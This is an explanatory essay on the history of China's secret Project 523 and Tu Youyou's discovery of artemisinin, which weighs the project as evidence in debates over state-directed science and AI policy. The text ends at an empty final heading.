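# Project 523 and artemisinin as a model of state-directed science for AI

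## Why China launched Project 523 and how it was run

Project 523 was a secret Chinese military programme, begun in 1967, to find new malaria drugs. It produced artemisinin, a sweet wormwood compound that is now the basis of standard malaria treatment. The pharmacologist Tu Youyou shared the 2015 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for her work on it. In AI policy debates, people cite the project to support China's "new whole-nation system", the state-led model of technology research that Xi Jinping has applied to AI, and to counter the claim that science fails under authoritarian rule.

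### A wartime request

Malaria comes from parasites that mosquitoes carry from person to person. The species *Plasmodium falciparum* causes the deadliest form, falciparum malaria. After the Second World War, doctors relied mainly on chloroquine, a synthetic drug. Chen (2014) recounts in *Development of antimalarial drugs and their application in China* that parasites that survived chloroquine spread through Southeast Asia in the early 1960s. The war in Vietnam was escalating in the same years.

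Both sides in the Vietnam War suffered badly from malaria. The US Army and Marines had nearly 82,000 cases between 1965 and 1971, according to a commonly cited figure that Yan repeats in *Discovering an Antimalarial Drug in Mao's China*. In *青蒿素的发现和发展* ("The discovery and development of artemisinin"), Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2017) cite health officials in Hanoi as saying that from 1961 to 1968 the North Vietnamese army had far more sick than wounded in every period except the first quarter of 1968, when the Tet Offensive began, and that most of the sick had malaria. The disease had nearly killed Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, in 1945, as White, Hien and Nosten (2015) note in *A Brief History of Qinghaosu*.

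North Vietnam lacked the means to develop its own drugs and asked China for help. Chinese accounts usually date the request to 1964 and say that Mao Zedong replied, "Solving your problem is the same as solving our own" (translated in Fu and Cianciolo (2015), *The secret Chinese operation that conquered malaria — and won a Nobel*). Maude, Woodrow and White (2010), in *Artemisinin Antimalarials*, instead say that Ho Chi Minh approached Premier Zhou Enlai in May 1967. The earlier date fits better because Li and Zhang (2019), in *青蒿素* ("Artemisinin"), a history based largely on internal files and interviews, report that Chinese researchers spent almost two years on field surveys and treatment before the programme began.

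The top leaders' personal involvement is less certain than popular accounts suggest. The World of Chinese's *the 1500 year war* (2017) attributes the project to a direct order from Mao. But Rao, Li and Zhang (2015), in *中药的科学研究丰碑* ("A monument in the scientific study of Chinese medicine"), found no document confirming that Mao or Zhou started it, and the official papers they saw named almost no one of ministerial rank or above.

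China also had a great deal of malaria at home, but the dates don't support accounts that give this as a motive for the project. China Daily's *They change the world with a noteless herb* (2024) says a new drug became urgent because cases peaked at more than 24 million. Yuan and colleagues place that figure in 1970, three years after the launch, and the review *Evolution of anti-malaria policies and measures in P.R. China* describes cases falling sharply every year from 1964 to 1967. The large domestic epidemics were also mainly of vivax malaria, a less deadly form, and chloroquine was in full supply. Chloroquine-resistant falciparum malaria was a threat on the border of Yunnan province, but that too was a wartime development.

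### What military status protected, and what it didn't

In 1966, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a decade of political violence and purges, and by 1967 most research in China had stopped. An ordinary civilian project of Project 523's size would have had little chance then, but Project 523 could go ahead because it was a war task. Institutes and staff took part under orders, and Li and Zhang think this is why the work ran fairly smoothly amid the turmoil. Fu and Cianciolo also credit military supervision with shielding the research from politics.

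According to Faurant (2011), in *From bark to weed*, the scientists did not much trust the promise that they would be protected from the Red Guards, the militant youth groups of the period. They moved chemical samples in small, inconspicuous flasks and wrote their results in old books that were easy to hide. Faurant, who later worked on licensing one of the drugs to a French company, draws on histories published decades afterwards, so the details may not be exact.

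In 1967 the planners of the research on Chinese medicines put qinghao, the herb that contains artemisinin, fifth on a list of remedies to study. Li and Zhang found no record that anyone followed this up. Cai Guoding, one of the researchers, told them in 2018 that Fu Fengyong, the professor who drafted the plan, had meant to study qinghao after changshan, an older malaria remedy. Before he could, the authorities pushed both researchers aside or sent them to a "May Seventh cadre school", a rural camp for manual labour and political study. If Cai remembered correctly, a purge inside a protected programme helped to delay its main discovery by up to four years. The purge may have made less difference than that, since Yan reports that many researchers later told historians they might have tested qinghao and missed its effect.

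Senior scientists were generally in danger, and Rao and colleagues write that by 1969 nearly all of them were unable to work. This helps explain how Tu, a junior researcher with only a first degree, came to lead a group at the Institute of Chinese Materia Medica in Beijing.

That institute's malaria work stopped in 1970, and accounts disagree about why. Yan blames the hunt for "May Sixteenth elements", a nationwide campaign against supposed counter-revolutionaries that drew in the whole institute. Yuan and colleagues, who work at the institute, say that the military academy that tested Tu's samples on infected mice had too much other work, and that her group had no animal tests of its own. Li and Zhang point to a staff shortage after Yu Yagang, a key member, left for other duties. These explanations could all be true, though an institute writing its own history has some reason to leave out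 a purge. Yu moved to bronchitis research, which had its own nationwide network of offices. Rao and colleagues ask whether the bronchitis campaign achieved something few people know about or simply went badly.

In April 1971 the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which head the government and the armed forces, circulated instructions on malaria research. At a national meeting in Guangzhou in May, the institute asked to leave the programme, but the Ministry of Health refused. By July the institute had restarted work with a new team under Tu, which made its first fully effective extract in October. The ministry's refusal is probably the strongest evidence that central command affected the outcome, because the institute would otherwise have dropped the search a few months before making that extract. In early 1975, after further setbacks, the institute was again ready to give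 up, and the head of the ministry rebuked it.

### The chain of command

Project 523 took its code name from 23 May 1967, the first day of a planning meeting in Beijing that lasted until 30 May. The State Science and Technology Commission, which ran civilian research policy, and the General Logistics Department of the People's Liberation Army held the meeting for ministries, army units, provinces and military regions. The army had asked the commission to join in.

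A leading group headed the project, with the commission as chair and the logistics department as deputy. Li and Zhang list the other members as the ministries of health and of chemical industry, the defence commission for science and industry, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 1971 the Ministry of Health took over as chair, the army's logistics health department became deputy, and the two commissions left the leadership.

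The national 523 office ran the project's daily business, handling administration and the exchange of research news. It was based in the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which supplied most of its staff. Two civilian academies and the state pharmaceutical company sent one person each. Regional 523 offices, also under military supervision, linked the national office to the institutes in their areas.

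In June 1967 the leading group sent the participants a three-year plan to develop drugs to treat resistant malaria, long-acting drugs to prevent it, and mosquito repellents. In an original version from an army research institute, quoted by Fu and Cianciolo, Chinese medicines had priority and participants were to "unify plans, divide labor to work together."

Four specialist groups worked on chemical synthesis, Chinese medicine, repellents, and prevention and treatment in the field. Later groups covered acupuncture, the rescue of patients with severe malaria, immunity, and chemicals and equipment for killing mosquitoes. Each group had to carry out its share of the plan and organise technical exchange among its members. The planners divided the tasks finely. In the Chinese medicine group, for example, nearly 20 units shared three projects, on changshan and similar drugs, folk remedies, and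 acupuncture. The Institute of Materia Medica of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences led the group, with a Shanghai acupuncture institute and the military academy as deputies.

Tu's institute joined later, because the search was going badly. By 1969 the programme had screened more than 10,000 compounds and herbs without a satisfactory result, Yuan and colleagues write, and on 21 January the heads of the national office visited the institute's parent academy to ask for help. Tu led a small team, at first only herself, in one institute of one specialist group, so Fu and Cianciolo are wrong to describe her as the head of Project 523.

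Li and Zhang call this a typical case of research driven by a task, often called mission science, in which a state sets a practical goal and assigns institutions to reach it. The assignments were less rigid than they look in the plan, since cooperation between units shifted with circumstances and the office could step in where it saw a gap. In 1970 it sent Gu Guoming, a researcher from the military academy, to help Tu's team choose and test remedies. In 1976, when artemisinin had proved effective but awkward to use, the office weighed the equipment and skills of the available units and gave the job of modifying the molecule to the Shanghai Institute of Materia Medica.

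### Meetings in place of journals

Because the project was secret, its scientists could not follow each other's work through published papers. The first paper on artemisinin's structure came out only in 1977, more than four years after Tu's team isolated the compound. Until then, scientists shared results mainly at the programme's own meetings.

On 8 March 1972, at a meeting in Nanjing, Tu told the Chinese medicine group that an ether extract of qinghao had cleared the parasites from infected mice and monkeys. Researchers from the Shandong Institute of Parasitic Diseases who attended the meeting went home and tried the method on local plants. In October they reported to the national office that their results agreed with Beijing's. The organisers' summary listed qinghao as only one of several plants for further work.

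Yunnan heard about qinghao late because Fu Liangshu, deputy head of the regional office there, missed the Nanjing meeting. He learned of it only in late November, at a conference of regional directors in Beijing, and told the province's drug research institute, which began to screen related local plants. By April 1973, Luo Zeyuan and her colleagues had isolated the active compound. Fu's absence had delayed Yunnan by more than eight months. It would hardly have mattered who attended if the findings had been shared in a journal article or even a circular.

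A drug factory in Guilin, in southern China, benefited from the same channel in 1977. Its chemist Liu Xu attended a meeting in Shanghai that June, where the Shanghai institute described its modified versions of artemisinin. By August he and his colleagues had made more than ten of their own. One was artesunate, which forms a water-soluble salt suitable for injection into a vein. It later became a standard drug for severe malaria. The programme also benefited unexpectedly from research on a different plant, yingzhao. Chemists found that its active substance was a peroxide, a compound with two oxygen atoms bonded together, which gave a hint to others who later worked out the structure of artemisinin.

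### How big was it?

The usual figure for Project 523's size is about 500 scientists, but writers use it in different ways. China Daily describes more than 500 researchers forming one collaborative team, which sounds like a standing workforce. Liang (2017), in *青蒿素分子和立体结构测定的历史回顾*, a memoir of the work on artemisinin's structure, counts more than 500 research staff and more than 60 research units that took part at some point from 1967 on. That is a cumulative total, so the number at work in any given year must have been smaller. The World of Chinese gives up to 3,000 scientists over 13 years, from about as many institutes as Liang counts, plus countless local staff. It doesn't explain the figure, which presumably includes people who contributed briefly. Rao and colleagues, who know the files, say only "at least several hundred".

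The count of institutions varies less. The usual figure is more than 60 research bodies over the life of the programme. Yan gives "more than 70" for 1971, in a description that includes pharmaceutical companies and chemical and spice factories, so the two figures may differ because they count different kinds of institution. For the work on artemisinin alone, Li and Zhang give 45 units by November 1978, most of which joined after the early trials had succeeded.

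### The American programme

During the Vietnam War, the US Army faced the same parasite and also responded with a state programme. The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, the army's main medical laboratory, coordinated the search for new drugs, which concentrated on synthetic chemicals. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* describes an earlier military programme that made chloroquine and several other antimalarials available when quinine ran short in the Second World War.

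The Americans screened compounds on a scale far beyond anything China could manage. Yuan and colleagues give a total of more than 200,000 by 1972, and Yan gives more than 250,000 over 12 years. These look like the same running total at two dates. Zhang (2015), in *青蒿素发现的科学启示* ("Scientific lessons from the discovery of artemisinin"), gives 300,000 but no end date. Zhang's figure for China, more than 40,000 compounds and herbs, is also high, but even by that count the Americans tested several times as many.

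Both Chinese articles add that the American search had failed. That is fair up to 1972, where Yuan and colleagues stop, but misleading about the programme as a whole, because its main product, mefloquine, was not yet ready. Mefloquine is a synthetic relative of quinine that first appeared in the scientific literature in 1971. Walter Reed first tested it in humans in 1975, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1989, according to the institute's history, *Walter Reed Army Institute of Research (WRAIR)*. It worked against chloroquine-resistant parasites and stayed in the body long enough for travellers and soldiers to take it once a week. More than 20 million people have used it.

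Mefloquine also had problems with testing and safety. *Malaria Prevention, Mefloquine Neurotoxicity, Neuropsychiatric Illness, and Risk-Benefit Analysis*, a study of its use in the Australian military, records that the early trials used prisoners, soldiers and people in developing countries, and that regulators first licensed the drug without a late-stage safety trial in healthy civilians. Reports of hallucinations, psychosis and suicidal behaviour accumulated in the 1990s, and in 2013 the Food and Drug Administration imposed its strongest warning.

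So China got the better drug, with far less money and equipment. But the comparison is weak evidence about state direction, because an army ran the Walter Reed search too. The two programmes differed more in where they looked for drugs. Walter Reed concentrated on synthetic compounds, while China developed useful synthetic drugs but also had chemists search centuries of herbal recipes. The results turned out to be compatible. *The human malaria-Aotus monkey model* notes that doctors now also give mefloquine together with artemisinin-type drugs, except in parts of Southeast Asia where the parasites have become resistant to mefloquine.

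## How artemisinin was found, tested and brought to patients

### The screening record

Tu Youyou joined Project 523 in January 1969 and within three months had gathered more than 2,000 remedies from medical texts, public submissions and older doctors. In April her academy printed 640 of them as a booklet for the national office. Qinghao appeared on page 15, well after the recipes for changshan. Tu (2011), in *The discovery of artemisinin (qinghaosu) and gifts from Chinese medicine*, later called the 640 remedies "hits" with possible antimalarial activity, but by the account of Yuan and colleagues, her group did not begin making extracts for malaria tests until May, after the booklet came out.

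Her first laboratory task was to stop changshan from making patients vomit. The best mixture she found reduced vomiting in pigeons but had almost no effect in cats. The group then turned to screening extracts, which it sent to the military academy. Staff there gave them to infected mice and measured the inhibition rate, the percentage by which a sample reduced the parasites compared with untreated mice. An ethanol extract of pepper reached 84%. That summer Tu and two colleagues took pepper, and a mixture of chilli and alum, to the malarial island of Hainan in the far south. Patients felt better but still had parasites. Pepper's high score in mice had not led to a cure in patients, which may be one reason why qinghao's first result caused so little excitement.

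In 1970, Yu Yagang, working with Gu Guoming from the military academy, drew up a shortlist from a compendium of malaria remedies published in Shanghai in 1965. The shortlist included aconite, smoked plum, turtle shell and qinghao. The institute sent the academy 166 samples in ten batches that year, and an ethanol extract of qinghao, in the last batch, scored 68%. Realgar, an arsenic mineral, had scored as high as 100%, but Yu thought it unsuitable for patients and regarded qinghao as the next best choice. Li and Zhang found that Yu's recollection matched the files. Yuan and colleagues instead say that Tu was in charge of the plants in that round and Yu was in charge of minerals and animal products. This difference matters to the later dispute over credit. The institute's malaria work stopped soon afterwards, and nobody followed up the qinghao result.

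When the work restarted in July 1971, the new team had its own infected mice. By early September it had tested more than 100 water extracts and 200 ethanol extracts, again with poor results. Li and Zhang found these scores for qinghao in the institute's records:

| Date | Sample | Solvent | Inhibition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Tenth batch | Ethanol | 68% |
| 26 July 1971 | No. 16 | Not stated | 12% |
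| 1 September 1971 | No. 114 | Ethanol | 40% |
| 4 October 1971 | No. 191 | Ether | 99% or 100% |

The archive contains both figures for sample 191, and the difference hardly matters. The repeat tests matter more, because the team had already failed to reproduce one promising qinghao score. At least eight more qinghao samples scored 99% or higher by the end of the year. Results varied at first and became fairly steady after 6 December.

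### Why cold ether worked

Tu credits the change of method to Ge Hong, a fourth-century physician who instructed readers of his handbook of emergency remedies to soak a handful of qinghao in water, wring it out and drink the juice. Most herbal recipes call for boiling, and Tu inferred from the difference that heat might have destroyed the active substance in her earlier extracts. Wringing also suggested that the remedy used young leaves, since stems give no juice. Later tests showed that the artemisinin is in the leaves and that the stems, which make up much of the plant's bulk, contain very little.

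Switching to ether changed both the extraction temperature and what the solvent could dissolve. Ether boils at about 35°C, so chemists can extract with it at low temperatures. It also dissolves oily substances, and artemisinin dissolves much better in oily solvents than in water. Yan gives weight to both changes. Li and Zhang, citing Tu's March 1972 report and a later file from the national office, write that she was thinking mainly about the solvent, because the old practice of wringing out juice suggested to her that the active part might be fat-soluble. Samples that the team made with other solvents that autumn still scored low, which also suggests that the solvent mattered a good deal. Pure artemisinin melts at 156–157°C, so boiling water alone may not damage it much, though boiling it with plant matter might.

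Ge Hong's recipe gave Tu a useful hint but not a working method, because artemisinin barely dissolves in water and cold water should extract little of it. The planners had already listed qinghao in 1967, and Yu had picked it from a modern compendium, so the handbook didn't lead the programme to the plant.

The ether extract still seemed toxic to animals. *Discovery of Artemisinin (Qinghaosu)* (Liao, 2009) reports that Tu removed an acidic portion that had no effect on malaria, leaving a neutral extract that was safer and more active. Her plants were also unusually low in artemisinin. Yuan and colleagues give a content of about 0.11% for plants from around Beijing, compared with 0.5% to 1% in the far south, so a laboratory in Guangzhou might have found the work easier.

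### From volunteers to patients

No drug factory would help during the Cultural Revolution, so the group made its extract in seven large water vats. Tu, who worked without proper ventilation, developed toxic hepatitis. Tissue from a few test animals then showed possible damage, and repeat tests didn't settle whether the extract had caused it. Malaria is seasonal, so more testing would have meant a year's delay. In July 1972 Tu and two colleagues took the extract themselves under observation in a Beijing hospital, and five more volunteers followed in August. None showed clear ill effects. The researchers later concluded that the problem was mainly with the animals.

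Tu then treated 21 patients in Hainan: 11 with vivax malaria, 9 with falciparum malaria and one with both. All 21 cleared their parasites. Nine patients in a Beijing hospital also responded. The first trial had come within a year of sample 191, partly because the researchers accepted risks to themselves instead of running more animal tests.

While Tu was away, her colleagues worked on isolating the active substance. Ni Muyun improved the preparation of the extract, and Zhong Yurong and her assistant Cui Shulian passed it through a column of silica gel, which separates compounds because some cling to the silica more strongly than others. On 8 November they obtained three kinds of crystal. Tests on mice in December showed that only the second kind, needle-shaped crystals of artemisinin, worked against malaria.

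The first trial of pure artemisinin, in Hainan in 1973, nearly discredited the drug. Of the first five patients, all with falciparum malaria, one responded, two had fewer parasites and two didn't improve. Tu's group found that the tablets were difficult to crush even with a mortar and pestle, so patients couldn't absorb the drug properly. The group sent capsules instead, which cleared both the symptoms and the parasites in three patients with vivax malaria. When the malaria season ended, only eight patients had taken artemisinin, and nobody yet knew whether it worked against falciparum malaria, the form that had prompted the programme.

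The Beijing institute also had serious trouble extracting the drug over the following year. If no other laboratory had been working on artemisinin, its development might well have stalled. But by the end of 1973 the Shandong and Yunnan teams had isolated the compound from their own plants. In May 1974 the Shandong team tried it on ten patients with vivax malaria, whose symptoms disappeared quickly. In follow-up of that province's trials, however, the disease returned in four out of five patients within two months.

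Chemists in Yunnan solved the supply problem. Luo Zeyuan found her first plants on a university campus during the 1973 Spring Festival, but the local variety contained only about 0.02% artemisinin. Her institute then bought a batch in Chongqing that had been grown in Youyang, Sichuan province, and contained ten times as much. In early 1974 the Yunnan chemists also switched from ether to solvent-grade petrol, then recrystallised the product in dilute alcohol, and could then make enough fairly pure drug for trials.

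Two Yunnan researchers took the drug into the field that September but found only three suitable patients. On 13 October, in Gengma county, they met Li Guoqiao, a doctor from Guangzhou whose team was treating cerebral malaria, in which falciparum parasites affect the brain. They gave him the drug with the approval of the 523 offices. Li's team treated 18 patients, including a pregnant woman with cerebral malaria. Together the two teams treated 21 people, 15 of them with falciparum malaria, and all responded.

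The project continued after Beijing's tablets failed because other institutes had their own plants, methods and patients, and an office could send the best supply of the drug to the doctor who had the right cases. This makes a stronger case for the programme's organisation than the discovery itself does.

The leaders made artemisinin a priority in 1975. Before the next round of trials, Li Guoqiao and other specialists trained the field staff to count parasites and take temperatures in the same way. By November 1978 the participating units had treated 6,555 patients with qinghao preparations. Of these, 2,099 received artemisinin itself: 1,511 with vivax malaria and 588 with falciparum, including 141 cerebral cases. Nearly all recovered quickly. But according to Maude and colleagues, parasites later reappeared in roughly 10% to 25% of cases, so the drug worked very fast but often didn't clear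 the infection completely. The trials also didn't establish how artemisinin compared with existing treatment for the sickest patients. The first large randomised trials in severe malaria began only in 1991.

The drug came too late for the war that had prompted the search, but in 1978 and early 1979 China stockpiled several hundred thousand ampoules of injectable artemisinin for military use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artemisinin's Rocky Road to Globalization* reports that the Chinese army was the first to use the new drugs in war, when it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

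### The structure and the better drugs

Tu's institute lacked the equipment to determine artemisinin's structure, so from February 1974 it sent chemists to the Shanghai Institute of Organic Chemistry, where Zhou Weishan's group used spectra and chemical reactions to identify the main parts of the molecule. The Institute of Biophysics in Beijing then passed X-rays through the crystals and calculated the positions of the atoms from how the rays scattered, which gave it the structure by early 1976.

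Artemisinin's formula, C₁₅H₂₂O₅, surprised chemists because it contains no nitrogen, which they had thought an antimalarial drug needed. The molecule contains a peroxide bridge, as the yingzhao research had suggested. The leading explanation of how the drug works is that the parasite releases iron as it digests blood, and the iron breaks this bridge, producing reactive fragments that damage the parasite. Researchers still disagree about the details.

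Once chemists knew artemisinin's structure, they could modify it deliberately. At the Shanghai Institute of Materia Medica, Li Ying and her colleagues found that the drug didn't work without its peroxide bridge, but that they could make it more potent by altering another part of the molecule. They started from dihydroartemisinin, which Tu's group had made in 1973. The Shanghai team found it about twice as potent as artemisinin but not very stable. But Tu describes it as more stable than artemisinin and ten times as effective, and her institute later developed it into a drug.

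The Shanghai chemists preferred artemether, a derivative about six times as active as artemisinin in their animal tests. It dissolves well in oil, so doctors could inject it into a muscle. Between 1978 and 1980 they gave it to 1,088 patients, 829 of them with falciparum malaria. All the falciparum patients recovered at first, but parasites returned within a month in 7.8% of them. In a later trial of artesunate, the Guilin factory's drug, about 49% of patients relapsed within a month of three-day intravenous treatment.

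Patients often relapsed after taking artemisinin drugs because the body clears the drugs within hours, leaving any surviving parasites free to multiply. In 1982 Zhou Yiqing and Teng Xihe of the military academy proposed adding a second drug that lasted longer. This went against the usual practice of pairing drugs that stay in the body for similar lengths of time. They settled on one part artemether to six parts lumefantrine, another product of Project 523. In an early trial, one of 24 patients with falciparum malaria relapsed. China approved the tablet in 1992, and it became the first artemisinin-based combination therapy.

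### Why the rest of the world waited

Scientists abroad had little chance to learn about artemisinin in the 1970s. The 1977 paper on its structure was in Chinese and credited only to a "collaboration research group". According to *Artemisinin 青蒿素*, a blog on the drug's history, the paper didn't mention malaria. An English paper on the drug's effects followed in 1979, again under a group's name. Liao thinks the lack of individual names on the papers helps explain why Tu remained so little known. China also didn't patent artemisinin, and once the structure was published, it was probably too late to claim the molecule itself in most countries.

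China remained cautious about sharing its research even after publication. At a meeting in Beijing in October 1981, Chinese researchers presented their results to the World Health Organization (WHO), whose representatives asked for plant samples and details of the extraction. According to Maude and colleagues, the Chinese side was reluctant to provide them. Three months later, Chinese officials ruled that all data, materials and negotiations involving foreigners had to go through the Ministry of Health's foreign affairs bureau, so that China would not lose out.

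The 1981 talks revealed gaps in China's data on toxicity and on how the body processes the drugs. In February 1982 a WHO delegation, which included a scientist from Walter Reed, toured laboratories and factories in several cities. None of the factories met international standards for making medicines. The visitors and their hosts agreed on seven joint projects, but the cooperation lapsed. In 1983 the WHO's tropical disease programme suggested that China work with Walter Reed instead, but more than two years of talks failed. Yan blames mistrust between China and the United States and misunderstandings about what each side wanted.

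Without waiting for the talks to succeed, Walter Reed's scientists found sweet wormwood growing in Virginia and near Washington, and in 1984 they published their own extraction of artemisinin. The Chinese had already made and rejected arteether, a close relative of artemether, but the WHO programme, in which the US Army had a strong say, chose to develop it. White and colleagues call the scientific case for this choice dubious. They also criticise the decision to concentrate on oil-based injections rather than tablets and intravenous drugs, which later became the main treatments. In 1994 another Walter Reed group reported that high doses of the oil-based drugs caused fatal brain damage in rats and dogs. This deterred some organisations, although doctors never confirmed the effect in people.

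Researchers in Vietnam, Thailand and Myanmar grew tired of waiting and ran their own trials with Chinese or Vietnamese drugs. The trials confirmed the Chinese claims. Secrecy is a good explanation for the delay up to 1979 but a much weaker one for the delay after that, because the results were by then public and foreign institutions made poor choices of their own.

China eventually reached foreign markets through a foreign company. In 1989 the State Science and Technology Commission took charge of selling the drugs abroad and brought in large state trading firms. On 20 September 1994 the Chinese side signed a licence agreement that let Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss company that later became part of Novartis, sell the artemether-lumefantrine tablet outside China as Coartem. Ciba-Geigy also helped its partners rebuild their factories to international standards. The agreement brought the drug to far more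 patients, but Chinese firms mostly ended up supplying raw material. The WHO had no Chinese antimalarial on its procurement list until 2007, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### When the WHO recommended it

The WHO adopted artemisinin combinations in stages, so writers disagree about the date. *WHO's Antimalarial Drug Combination Therapy* came out of a technical consultation in Geneva in April 2001. A year later, the medical charity MSF (2002) welcomed a public WHO appeal for countries to switch to newer medicines. At the time, the advice applied to places where the older drugs were failing, according to UN News' *Use of new anti-resistance malaria medicines urged by UN health agency*.

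The WHO's change of policy must have begun before 2005, the date given by Tu, Liao and Yan, because more than 50 governments had already followed its advice by the time of a press release that year (Scoop, *World Health Organization urges responsible use of antimalarial medicines*). Maude and colleagues date the policy for areas with resistance to 2004. In 2006, the first edition of the WHO's treatment guidelines recommended combinations as the first treatment for uncomplicated falciparum malaria everywhere, 27 years after the English paper and more than 34 years after sample 191.

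The final delay was partly financial, because the new combinations cost many times as much as chloroquine and donors were slow to pay for them even though the cheaper drugs no longer worked. Once funding arrived, public and private purchases grew from 11 million courses in 2005 to 337 million in 2014. In large trials in severe malaria, artesunate cut deaths by about 35% in Asia and 22.5% among African children compared with quinine.

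### Use and resistance today

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *World Malaria Day 2026* that artemisinin combinations remain the main treatment for malaria. The disease still caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with about 95% of the deaths in sub-Saharan Africa.

Resistance is the main threat to artemisinin drugs. Researchers reported in 2009 that artesunate was clearing parasites unusually slowly in Pailin, in western Cambodia. Shops there had sold artemisinin drugs without a partner drug for decades, often in doses too small to cure, which helped the hardier parasites survive and spread. In 2006 the WHO told manufacturers to stop selling artemisinin drugs without a partner drug, but this was too late to keep those parasites from spreading.

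Such slow clearance, known as partial resistance, doesn't by itself make a combination fail, but it leaves more parasites for the second drug to kill. Zhou and colleagues list confirmed cases in Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania. In August 2026, allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Growing Malaria Drug Resistance Posing Threat to Frontline Treatment* reported that a nationwide genetic study had found mutations linked to partial resistance in Ethiopia too. The country's standard treatment is artemether-lumefantrine, the combination the military academy's researchers began developing in 1982.

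## How Chinese officials use the story, from the Nobel Prize to AI

### Who got the credit

Until 2011, prizes for artemisinin went to institutions and groups. Ren, a historian of science in Beijing, lists them in *屠呦呦获奖争议令人深思* ("The dispute over Tu Youyou's prize deserves thought", 2016). In 1978 a national science conference honoured the 523 group at Tu's institute, and in 1982 the State Science and Technology Commission gave six institutes a second-class invention award. In 1996 a Hong Kong foundation gave a joint prize to ten scientists, including Tu. In 2004 the King of Thailand gave the Prince Mahidol Award to a Chinese research group whose membership remains unclear. Chinese officials influenced the choice of winners in both 1996 and 2004.

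The honours for Project 523 as a whole favoured its organisers. Three civilian agencies and the army's logistics department gave certificates to 134 units. The leading group for malaria research also gave certificates to 85 individuals, all of whom had overseen the work for the group itself, a ministry, a province or a military region.

In 2011 Louis Miller and Xinzhuan Su, malaria researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, traced the discovery to Tu. That September she alone won the Lasker award for clinical research, a leading American medical prize. According to Ren, Miller had asked several of the most important artemisinin scientists about possible winners, and they thought Tu should win. On 5 October 2015 the Nobel Assembly gave her half of the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, as Fortune (2015) reported. William Campbell and Satoshi Omura shared the other half for a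 treatment against parasitic worm diseases.

The prizes intensified an old dispute over credit. Critics said that artemisinin would not exist without Project 523, that several teams had made important contributions, and that all the earlier awards had been collective. Ren accepts all of this but doesn't think it counts against Tu. He argues that Project 523 and artemisinin are separate achievements, since officials credited the project with 89 results between 1967 and 1980, of which 25 were in mosquito control and only 12 in Chinese medicine. The Shandong and Yunnan teams isolated the compound after learning of Tu's work. The Chinese state awards recognised institutions for completing a task, whereas the Nobel Prize rewards a decisive advance by at most three living people. Ren thinks that advance was Tu's proposal to extract qinghao with ether.

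Ren's case for Tu is strong because it doesn't depend on who chose the plant. Even if Yu Yagang picked qinghao in 1970, his extract was much weaker than the one Tu's team later made with ether. But the case covers only one of the many steps needed to make a drug. Nobel rules also let at most three people share a prize, and Campbell and Omura were two of them, so there was no place for anyone from Project 523 besides Tu.

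Ren also rejects the idea that the project's organisation made its science special. He warns readers not to be misled by the leading groups, coordination meetings and revolutionary slogans, because the scientists were doing what scientists normally do, making guesses, testing them and discarding most of them. He sharply criticises official control of prizes, asking whether Tu could have won the Lasker or the Nobel if Chinese officials had handled the nominations. He writes that she was nominated for China's top science award in 2012 and lost. She received it in 2017, after the Nobel, and the state gave her the Medal of the Republic in 2019.

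### What officials and scientists said in 2015

In her first statement after the Nobel announcement, Tu called the discovery a successful example of collective research on Chinese medicine (quoted in Zeng 2015, *万千宠爱集于一身*, "All honours on one person"). On 8 October, three days after the announcement, the China Association for Science and Technology, the official body for the country's scientists, invited more than 20 officials and researchers to congratulate her. Its journal, *Science & Technology Review* (2015), printed a transcript.

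Shang Yong, the association's Party secretary, chaired the meeting. He said the prize proved that Chinese scientists could reach the top, and he told them to keep firmly to a path of independent innovation under Chinese socialism. He hoped for a burst of more Nobel prizes. Hou Jianguo, a vice-minister of science, said researchers should choose topics that serve major national and social needs.

Ba Denian, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, came closest to the later official reading. He said China had the ability, the advantage and the successful experience of "concentrating strength to do big things", and that once it had settled on a target it should concentrate its strength even if the effort failed. The phrase is a standard summary of the "whole-nation system", a term nobody at the meeting used.

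Other speakers were more careful. Shi Yigong, a structural biologist and vice-president of Tsinghua University, agreed that joint research was an advantage of China's social system. He gave the recent example of cryo-electron microscopes, which Chinese institutions had been able to buy while some old American universities could not. But he worried that people would read too much into the prize, and asked that it not become a reason to neglect basic research. Shen Yan, deputy director of the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, thought scientists still had to work out how to balance state needs with free exploration, and how to judge collective and individual contributions.

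He Fuchu, president of the military academy that had housed the national 523 office, pointed out that the breakthrough had come from a little-known institute in an unfashionable field. He wanted funders to look beyond popular topics, paper counts and honours. His was the most surprising comment, because the head of that academy might have been expected to praise central planning.

Tu again said artemisinin was the result of everyone's efforts. She also complained that nobody had organised the follow-up research well, so scientists still didn't understand how the drug worked. She hoped China would use the prize to create better incentives for young researchers.

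This was a celebration, and many of the speakers ran bodies that fund or direct research, so their praise for organised research isn't strong evidence. Articles in the same issue of the journal were also divided. Duan (2015), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, praised Project 523's top-level design in *青蒿本异草 呦呦闻鹿鸣*, an essay on the method behind the discovery, and argued that the prize in effect recognised everyone in the project. Rao and colleagues compared artemisinin with arsenic trioxide, a leukaemia drug that also came from Chinese medicine but was found by a small group through its own free exploration.

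### The state-media version

By 2021 the official interpretation had become much simpler. Fu Lili (2021), a reporter for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, wrote in *青蒿素：“中国神草”炼就全球抗疟良药* ("Artemisinin: China's 'miracle herb' becomes a malaria cure for the world") that artemisinin "is the result of the whole-nation system". She also called the drugs a product of collectivism and a masterpiece of independent innovation.

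Fu Lili introduces the claim with a remark by Tu that only large, organised teams can gradually defeat malaria, but Tu was talking about controlling the disease around the world, not finding a drug. The rest of the article is mostly about Tu and her institute, with the familiar scenes of old medical books, water vats and researchers testing the extract on themselves. It leaves out the Shandong, Yunnan and Guangzhou teams, whose work after 1972 is the best evidence for Fu Lili's claim, so a reader would learn about a determined scientist but find little support for what the article says about the state.

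### How the new whole-nation system works

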